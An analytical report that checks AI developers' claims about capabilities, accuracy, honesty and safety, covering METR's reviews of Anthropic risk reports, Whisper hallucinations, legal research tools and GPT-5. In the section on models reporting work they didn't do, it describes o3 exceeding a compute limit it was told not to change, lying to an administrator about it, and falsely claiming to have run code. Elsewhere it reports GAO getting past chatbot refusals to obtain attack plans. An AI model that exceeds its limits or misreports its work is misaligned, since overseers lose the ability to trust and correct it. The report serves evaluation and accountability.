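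These scores are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a pass/fail version whose results can't be compared with the figures above, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97. Once a model passes nearly every task, the benchmark can't support any claim about what the model lacks.

METR has the same trouble with its longer tasks. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR gives no precise estimates for models that reach that range. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to reach it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting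 harder to measure.

Outside analysts may have to rely on the developer's own testing. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. If Anthropic's testing had failed to bring out the model's full capabilities on the benchmarks, much of the error would have carried over into METR's assessment.

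### The survey of 16 staff

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work autonomously to be informative. In its February risk report, the company still argued that there was a very low risk of this model, or a weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic also reasoned that the model could not automate other dangerous fields, because AI research would probably be automated first.

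The main evidence for the first step was an internal survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

The lowest answer covered every probability from zero to nearly 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance of the model automating a junior researcher's job within three months, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A 40% chance is not very low, but the survey would have produced the same result if everyone had thought the chance was 1%.

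Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people who had chosen the lowest answer. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic shared.

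Selective follow-up can bias a result even when nobody is pressured. If four people misread the question, and two give answers that are too alarming while two give answers that are too reassuring, contacting only those with alarming answers will correct the first two mistakes and leave the others, so the total will look safer than it should.

Anthropic summarized the outcome by writing that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But it disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. It explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the employee's only recorded answer was not the reassuring one, and Anthropic had counted it as if it were.

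METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR's summary of the original version lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. METR suggested stating instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. It also expected Anthropic to describe the software improvements as "modest". The survey had asked only about modest improvements, so leaving the word out made the result sound slightly stronger. METR left both complaints out of the updated review, assuming Anthropic would make the changes. It recommends reading the original, since only that version assesses the report as METR received it.

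The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that brings stricter requirements, and employees read in the opening line that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The label on the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these issues and the small sample minor. It was more concerned that employees might be bad at this kind of forecast. Its own randomized trials of AI and programmers' productivity had made it doubt survey answers about how AI affects people's work, especially answers about the upper limit of what an unfamiliar model could do.

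### What METR wanted changed

METR recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting employees give any percentage. It asked for a larger sample, more neutral wording, and a description of what access each participant had to the model and for how long. It also suggested other kinds of evidence, such as how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were becoming more efficient and how much the company was spending on each research input.

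The finer scale would help most, because a survey of 160 employees with the original answers would still have grouped together all probabilities from 0 to 50%. But a finer scale would not make people good at judging small probabilities, so the recommendation to measure the pace of research directly seems more promising in the long run. METR's list does not include a remedy for the selective follow-ups, but Anthropic could contact every participant, or a random selection, regardless of their answers.

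Even with a better survey, the rest of the argument would have gaps. METR thought it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly. It objected more strongly to the assumption that only full automation matters. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. So although METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, it rated itself "uncertain" on whether that was enough to call the risk low.

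### An inadequate case for a conclusion METR shared

METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish that the risk was very low, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had had nothing else to go on. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own in the key fields, and because the model had been publicly available for months without credible reports of it automating any of them.

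This is a clear case of *evidence that does not support* a claim, though the claim may well be true. METR's agreement with the claim is some reassurance about Opus 4.6 itself. But the lack of supporting evidence matters more for judging how Anthropic decides what is safe to release, because months of uneventful public use can't inform a decision made before the public has the model.

That evidence also can't help with a model the company keeps to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August risk report covered such a model, apparently more powerful than the best one on sale. No outside user could have noticed if "Model 2" had begun to automate a field of research, and Anthropic's own employees were best placed to see it.

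### A threshold at twice the speed

By August, Anthropic was using a different test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in the July version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic crosses it when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
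- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This partly answers METR's objection about full automation, because a company can cross the threshold while people still direct the work. It also replaces a forecast about a model with a measurement of the company's pace. Outsiders can make only part of that measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in the rate. Including unreleased models makes that much harder to argue.

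In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its main software.

The private version that METR read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that the speedup behind one of the company's leading indicators was 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the pace as about double than as less than double.

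METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed with Anthropic only in part. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. METR did not show that Anthropic's "not yet" was false. An estimate of 1.97, with considerable uncertainty, is too close to 2 to support a confident answer either way.

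METR's separate study of the company's pace, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how wide that uncertainty is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the team judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. An index that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively attributed roughly 80% of the increase in October to AI.

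The choice of baseline could matter as much as the measurement. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much, while METR compared the recent rate with a whole earlier period. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year on average over that period but by 13 a year in the fastest sustained stretch. A rise of 20 points a year would be double the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest stretch. Brinsa mentions a related concern, that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later increase look larger than it is.

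This assessment again included staff opinion. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that the figure is compatible with a doubling in the pace of overall progress. For that to happen, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. In a simple model where researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, this would take four to nine times as much labor, the square of the algorithmic speedup. She raises the labor estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find.

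The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the assumed importance of labor. For a 2.5-times improvement in algorithms, researchers need to be about 4 times as productive if labor's exponent in the model is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 21 times as productive if it is 0.3. A poll result of 5 or 20 could therefore have seemed to fit too.

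Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". If the speedup is that hard to measure, Anthropic can't easily show that it is below a factor of two, and because the threshold is meant as an early warning, the company has little reason to wait for certainty.

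## Do published claims about accuracy and honesty hold up?

Claims about accuracy and honesty ought to be easier to check than claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because they mostly concern ordinary use. To show that a capability is missing, a developer has to consider what the model could do under the best conditions anyone might arrange. To check accuracy, an analyst can give the product a few hundred typical jobs and count the mistakes, though much of the disagreement has been about what to count as a mistake.

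### Whisper and the sentences nobody spoke

Whisper is OpenAI's model for turning recorded speech into text. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing Whisper* (2022), that the model "approaches human level robustness and accuracy on English speech recognition".

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper accompanying Whisper, compared it with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The researchers measured the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Four services used only human transcribers, who beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance and beat Whisper by 1.15 points. To test robustness, meaning accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of recording,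 the researchers compared Whisper with one person, labelled "Alec" in a chart, who is presumably Alec Radford, the paper's first author.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for a kind of mistake that the word error rate hides. They took 13,140 clips, averaging about ten seconds, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran every clip through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then picked out those where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said. This worked because the text Whisper made up usually changed between runs, while its transcription of real speech stayed much the same. They confirmed by hand that 187 clips (1.4% of the total) had transcripts containing text that nobody had spoken. In one, a speaker describes a boy taking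 an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had a "terror knife" and killed a number of people.

The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts containing invented text to be harmful, because the text was violent, contained made-up facts about people such as names or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. The 1.4% rate of invented text is probably too low, since their method missed any invention that was identical in both runs. The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%). People with aphasia pause more, and invented text was more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech.

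The word error rate counts all these mistakes equally. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 words. A transcript that gets 15 of them wrong has an error rate of 1.5%, and so does one that gets every word right but adds a 15-word sentence about a killing. Readers can often correct a misheard word, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", an example from Koenecke and colleagues, but they have no similar clue that a fluent sentence was never spoken.

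OpenAI's "human level" claim was true only in a narrower setting. Koenecke and colleagues found many of Whisper's transcripts highly accurate, and its word error rate was in line with what OpenAI had published. But "human level" suggests that the model makes the kinds of mistakes people make, and professional transcribers do not invent text to fill pauses. OpenAI knew this. In the paper's limitations section, Radford and colleagues describe many of the remaining errors as "decidedly non-human" and list "complete hallucination" among them. The model card for a later version of Whisper on Hugging Face also warns of text that nobody spoke and recommends against using the model in high-risk domains. These disclosures count in OpenAI's favor, although the launch post only links to such documents without mentioning the problem.

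Other users found much higher rates than 1.4%. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reports that one researcher found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected, and that a developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. These rates are for whole transcripts, while the study's is for short clips. If 1.4% of ten-second clips contain an invention, and clips are independent, a ten-minute recording has a 57% chance of containing at least one, and a half-hour recording has a 92% chance. The users' reports are still anecdotes, and the article is not fully independent of the study, because Schellmann worked on both.

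Medical centers were adopting Whisper despite the warnings. Burke and Schellmann report that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool built on it by the company Nabla, which estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, so the study's error rate may not apply to the tool. Nobody could measure its error rate from past visits, because it erased the original audio. Nabla said that it did this for data safety and that clinicians had to edit and approve the notes, but a clinician who approves a note from memory could easily miss a plausible fabrication.

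OpenAI told Burke and Schellmann that it appreciated the findings, continually studied how to reduce hallucinations and used feedback in its updates. There is evidence of improvement. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips that had produced invented text, only 12 did so again in December 2023. Some of the others would have had no invented text by chance, but the earlier runs suggest that about 150 clips would have failed again if nothing had changed.

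The comparison with competitors is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose clips on which Whisper had failed. They ran the same 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies and found no comparable invented text. Another service might invent text on different clips, which this test would not reveal.

The problem persists in versions of Whisper that people still run. OpenAI released the model openly, so copies remain in use even if the company improves its own service. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, which can spread its defects. The failures are clearest in recordings with no speech, where the correct transcript is empty and any text is an error. Standard accuracy tests can't include these recordings, because calculating the word error rate would mean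 dividing by zero spoken words. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 86.88% of their non-speech recordings. They reduced this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 40.3% for the same version. The two studies presumably used different sounds, and neither figure applies to recordings of people talking.

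### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Vendors of legal research tools and their critics disagreed about what a hallucination is. Courts had already reprimanded some lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both promised safer tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, wrote that it avoided hallucinations through "checks and balances that ensure our answers are grounded in good law". In February 2024 one of its executives said that its technology reduced them "to nearly zero".

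That technology is *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives both to a language model. The model can draw on the documents and depends less on what it retained from training. But the search may return the wrong cases, and the model may misread relevant ones.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, wrote or adapted 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not later select the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if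 it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, or if the answer was correct but gave no source for its main points. A fourth person, who had not seen the first three graders' marks, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with them on 85%.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average answer, in words |
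|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 18% | 175 |

With 202 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column mainly because it so often gave no complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

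Westlaw's error rate is higher partly because its answers are longer and so have more places to go wrong. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, giving answers as long as Westlaw's would raise Lexis+ AI's error rate from 17% to about 26%, which would account for roughly half of the gap between the two.

The table combines two rounds of testing because Magesh and colleagues could not get access to AI-Assisted Research the first time. They asked Thomson Reuters three times, and the company refused. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which customers also reach through Westlaw, and published the results. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product. It had a point, because Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers, not the general body of cases and statutes. That explains many of the incomplete answers. However, the company marketed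 those guides for general legal research, and it had prevented a test of AI-Assisted Research.

After the first results came out, Thomson Reuters provided access to AI-Assisted Research. The researchers ran the same questions through it in late May 2024 and found about twice as many accurate answers, but nearly twice as many hallucinated ones. In one answer, the tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Other answers gave the opposite of what a court had held or relied on a decision that a higher court had overruled.

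The verdicts depend on each company's wording:

- Thomson Reuters' promise that its checks "ensure" answers grounded in good law is *refuted*. An assurance of that kind cannot survive repeated answers based on bad law.
- Its "nearly zero" claim may be *true only in a narrower setting*. The executive seems to have used "hallucination" to mean only the invention of a case, statute or regulation that doesn't exist. The study's overall rate does not measure that. But the company had also defined hallucinations in a press release as plausible answers that are "completely false", and the claim looks much worse under that definition.
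- LexisNexis's claim is also *true only in a narrower setting*, at best. The study found that Lexis+ AI did link to real legal documents. Asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited and described a real case, but Wilgarten is a fictional judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case existed.

Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, made the strongest claim, that its product CoCounsel "does not make up facts". The study did not test CoCounsel.

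When LexisNexis later released a second version of its product, it narrowed its promise, writing that "our promise is not perfection" and that the promise covered linked citations. This is a fairer description of what the product did, but a lawyer who relies on an answer needs the cited case to support that answer as well as to exist.

Magesh and colleagues chose some questions to expose weaknesses that retrieval would not fix, so the hallucination rates may be higher than a law firm would see in normal use. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the researchers gave GPT-4 no database and told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it hallucinate more. The results are also from early 2024, and the companies have had more than two years to replace the models and the search software, so these rates are not a reliable guide to what they sell now.

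### Two settlements and what they left open

A settlement usually ends a case before a judge has ruled on whether the advertised figure was true.

In its case against Workado, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) compared the 98 percent accuracy the company advertised for its AI-text detector with the 53 percent found in independent testing. The settlement required Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims about the detector's effectiveness. It did not establish that the 53 percent figure was correct or how well the detector worked on academic writing, which the FTC said it was built for.

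A teacher could learn little from even a correct accuracy figure without knowing how the errors divide between human-written and machine-written text. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which students wrote 950 and a machine wrote 50, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 98 percent accuracy, it would flag 49 machine-written essays and 19 written by students, so more than a quarter of the accusations would be false. At 53 percent, it would flag about 470 essays, about 450 of them written by students, and the school would do better to ignore it.

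The Texas attorney general's settlement with Pieces Technologies left even more questions unanswered. The company advertised a rate of less than one severe hallucination in 100,000. To show this with the usual 95% confidence, it would need about 300,000 outputs in a row without a severe error. If a clinician took five minutes to check each one against the patient's record, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. Pieces may have used automatic checks, or it may have counted something smaller than a whole summary. If the rate was per word, and a typical summary had 200 words, one in 100,000 would mean a severe error in one summary out of 500.

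The settlement did not replace the advertised rate with a measured one, and Pieces stood by its figure. The public explanation or audit that the settlement required could show whether the rate is accurate, but the *evidence does not support* the claim, at least until the company publishes its method or an audit. The attorney general did not need to find a harmed patient to get the settlement. For hospitals, the required explanation could be more useful than a fine, because it would let them judge whether the rate applied to their own use.

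### When a model reports work it didn't do

A model can also produce a false report that it has run a program, checked a source or finished a task. This differs from getting facts wrong because the user often relies on the report to decide whether to check the work.

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running any. This is a serious fault, but it doesn't contradict any specific claim in OpenAI's published safety tests. The hallucination tests that OpenAI reported for o3, SimpleQA and PersonQA, didn't measure whether the model described its own actions truthfully. The finding also doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that o3 could use Python, because Transluce tested the model without that tool.

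OpenAI had published evidence that pointed the same way. The o3 system card includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models. In one test, the model had 100 units of computing credit and was told not to change the limit, but it raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit, and it made up another explanation. In another test, it promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. OpenAI called such behavior "relatively harmless" but warned everyday users about discrepancies between the models' statements and actions.

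Apollo had given the model a goal and strongly nudged it to pursue that goal, so a reader could have dismissed Apollo's results as artificial. Transluce's finding made that harder, because a model can falsely report running code without a scenario about quotas and administrators. Transluce exposed a gap in OpenAI's measurements, but there was no claim to overturn, so none of the four verdicts applies. The finding does not cover current models, and even in 2025 it applied to a version that customers did not receive.

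### How OpenAI measures honesty now

By September 2026, OpenAI was measuring this behavior directly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether a model deceives its users. The first uses coding tasks and counts false statements in the model's final message about what it did, which tools it had, what it checked or what it was still working on. The second uses a task that would normally require a web search, but with the search tool unavailable. The model fails if it does not disclose this in its final message.

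At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work in the coding test four times as often as Astra. In the search test, it failed ten times as often. These ratios suggest a large improvement, but they don't show how often Astra misleads people. A fall from 80% to 20% would be fourfold, and so would a fall from 4% to 1%. The card charts the underlying rates, but they don't show how often Astra misleads people in ordinary use either, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty. It also left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage this kind of deception. Someone using ChatGPT may see less deception than the tests suggest.

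OpenAI's main hallucination test has changed as well. The company tested o3 on fixed sets of factual questions. It tested Astra on real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured whether Astra made any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures. The company warns that these cases are especially difficult and that the error rates do not reflect ordinary use.

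The new test is closer to what people ask, but it has a bias that the warning doesn't cover. If two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong, only 2 of those questions may be the same. When a tester gives both models the 10 questions the older one got wrong, the older model will fail all 10 and the newer one will fail 2. The newer model will look five times as reliable, although the two are equally good. The size of this effect for Astra depends on which earlier models produced the flagged errors and how consistently Sol repeats its mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of resistance to misuse, where it expected older models to do badly because it had designed the prompts to defeat them. The competitors' perfect record on Whisper's 187 bad clips has the same weakness.

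A test built from users' complaints also misses the errors that users don't notice. A lawyer might flag a case that doesn't exist but accept a model's wrong description of a real one. Magesh and colleagues considered the second kind of error potentially more dangerous.

Answer length affects these measures too, though not always in the same direction as in the legal study. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, gives credit for each useful point, so longer answers tend to score higher. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7 and Sol's from 64.1 to 60.5. The gap between them barely changes because their answers were about equally long, but the adjustment would matter in a comparison with a model that writes longer answers. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen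 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the original tests. The company deserves credit for announcing the correction, which also shows that such figures can still be wrong after a launch.

No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the hallucination test or either deception test. Anyone could run the old hallucination test, because OpenAI had released the SimpleQA questions. The new one uses conversations from OpenAI's own users, so outsiders can't repeat it unless the company shares them. An outside analyst could check the deception claims more easily by writing new tasks of the same kind. If a model reports that it ran a program or searched the web, the transcript will show whether it did, and the analyst doesn't need to be an expert in the subject to tell.

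## Do models refuse harmful requests and protect users as claimed?

Developers also claim that their models refuse dangerous requests and respond well to users in distress. Outsiders can test these claims much as they test accuracy, by sending prompts and reading the answers. But grading these answers is harder than checking whether a cited court case exists, because clinicians often disagree about the best reply to someone who is thinking about suicide.

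### Did GPT-5 get better or worse with people in distress?

Two apparently opposite findings about GPT-5 came out in October 2025. In mid-October, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harms, reported that GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior in conversations related to mental health.

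CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. It counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, as Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. (The 99% in Quinn's title appears to count answers that encouraged the user to continue the conversation, which is a different measure.) OpenAI had three kinds of evidence, and they don't all use the same baseline:

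| Evidence | Newer model | Compared with | Material | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH's test | GPT-5 before the October update | GPT-4o | 120 prompts per model | CCDH | 21% more harmful answers |
| OpenAI's live traffic | GPT-5, October | GPT-5, August | Real ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's estimate | 65% to 80% fewer responses falling short |
| OpenAI's clinician ratings | GPT-5, October | GPT-4o | More than 1,800 responses to hard cases | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses |
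| OpenAI's automated tests | GPT-5, October | GPT-5, August | More than 1,000 hard conversations per topic | Language models | On self-harm and suicide, failures fell from 23% to 9% |

OpenAI replied to CCDH that the group had tested GPT-5 before the October update. That is a good defense of the updated model, but not of the original. CCDH had tested roughly the version that OpenAI later improved on, so both findings can be true. GPT-5 could have been worse than GPT-4o in August and better by October.

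OpenAI's own figures are weak evidence that the August version of GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in conversations about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. If the same reduction held on the automated test, where the October model failed 9% of the time, GPT-4o would have failed about 19% of the time. The August model failed 23% of the time. This calculation can't settle the question because it combines results from different conversations and graders. OpenAI did not publish a direct comparison of the August model with GPT-4o alongside these figures.

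CCDH's result bears more directly on the August launch claim that GPT-5 advanced the "frontier of AI safety", but it is only weak evidence against that claim on these four topics. GPT-5 did nine percentage points worse than the older model, and with 120 answers from each, the sampling error is about 13 points either way. Both models presumably got the same prompts, which could make the comparison more precise. Chance is an unlikely explanation if GPT-5 did worse on 11 prompts and better on none, but it could easily account for the difference if GPT-5 did worse on 30 and better on 19.

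OpenAI also objected that CCDH had used the API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model. In a technical brief on its own audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) says it measures the API and the public chat window separately because the API is the closest outsiders can get to the model's own behavior, while the chat window may add filters, instructions and other protections. OpenAI's October figures are for ChatGPT, where the company had begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models. CCDH's test may therefore overstate the harm that ChatGPT's users faced, and MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) goes too far in describing the finding as one about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". The objection is weaker against CCDH's comparison of the two models, since CCDH presumably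 used the API for both.

The graders also looked for different things. CCDH counted harmful answers, while OpenAI counted any response that did not fully comply with its written guides, which could include a harmless reply that failed to suggest professional help. GPT-5 also used a new approach called *safe-completion*, in which the model tries to give whatever help it safely can instead of refusing outright. According to MLex, CCDH considered this less effective than the old refusals. The two organizations might well disagree about how to grade a reply that gives some of the requested information along with a helpline number.

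CCDH did not test the updated model, so its work cannot justify applying any of the four verdicts to OpenAI's October claim. The claim therefore depends on OpenAI's own evidence, which more strongly supports that the model improved than how much it improved.

The 65% to 80% range comes from live traffic, where the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 5 in every 10,000, contain signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would flag about 15 messages, 10 of them false alarms. The measured improvement would then largely reflect how the model handles people who were never in danger. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives, but outsiders can't check how many because they can't see the conversations.

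The automated tests have a different weakness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. On the new mental health test, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, failures fell by a little under half, which is a real gain but smaller than the headline figure. The announcement describes 92% of answers as "compliant with our desired behaviors". The addendum reports what look like the same scores, but as a measure of whether the model avoided disallowed content, which a poor reply can easily do.

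The clinicians' ratings seem the most persuasive of the three, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and chose the cases. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. If half the responses were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the ratings are informative but quite noisy. For comparing the October model with GPT-4o, the clinicians' range of 39% to 52% is more useful than the headline range, but it applies to hard cases.

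CCDH's individual prompts also provide little evidence of how models behave in long conversations, where a user's distress may become clear only gradually. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. In a May 2026 follow-up, it still called recognizing risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

### GAO's four covert tests

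In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes one test of each platform, with two randomly assigned to a scenario involving explosives and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards on all four responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. GAO got past them every time and, in under 12 hours per platform, obtained information that it judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

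*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that GAO investigators checked the chatbots' answers by consulting a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and by visiting suggested locations. The investigators did not build or attack anything.

The companies had not promised that their safeguards would always work. Anthropic told GAO that it designs them "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated," so it uses several layers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5's October 2025 version had reported that the model avoided disallowed content in 96.8% of tests that combined requests about violence with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. If each attempt had an independent 3.2% chance of success, someone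 who made 22 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. GAO tested later products, and real attempts aren't independent, but its result still shouldn't have surprised anyone who had read OpenAI's figure carefully.

GAO's tests would refute a claim that these products never help plan an attack, but not a claim that a model usually refuses. The latter claim is *true only in a narrower setting* if readers take it to mean that the model will also keep refusing a user who persists.

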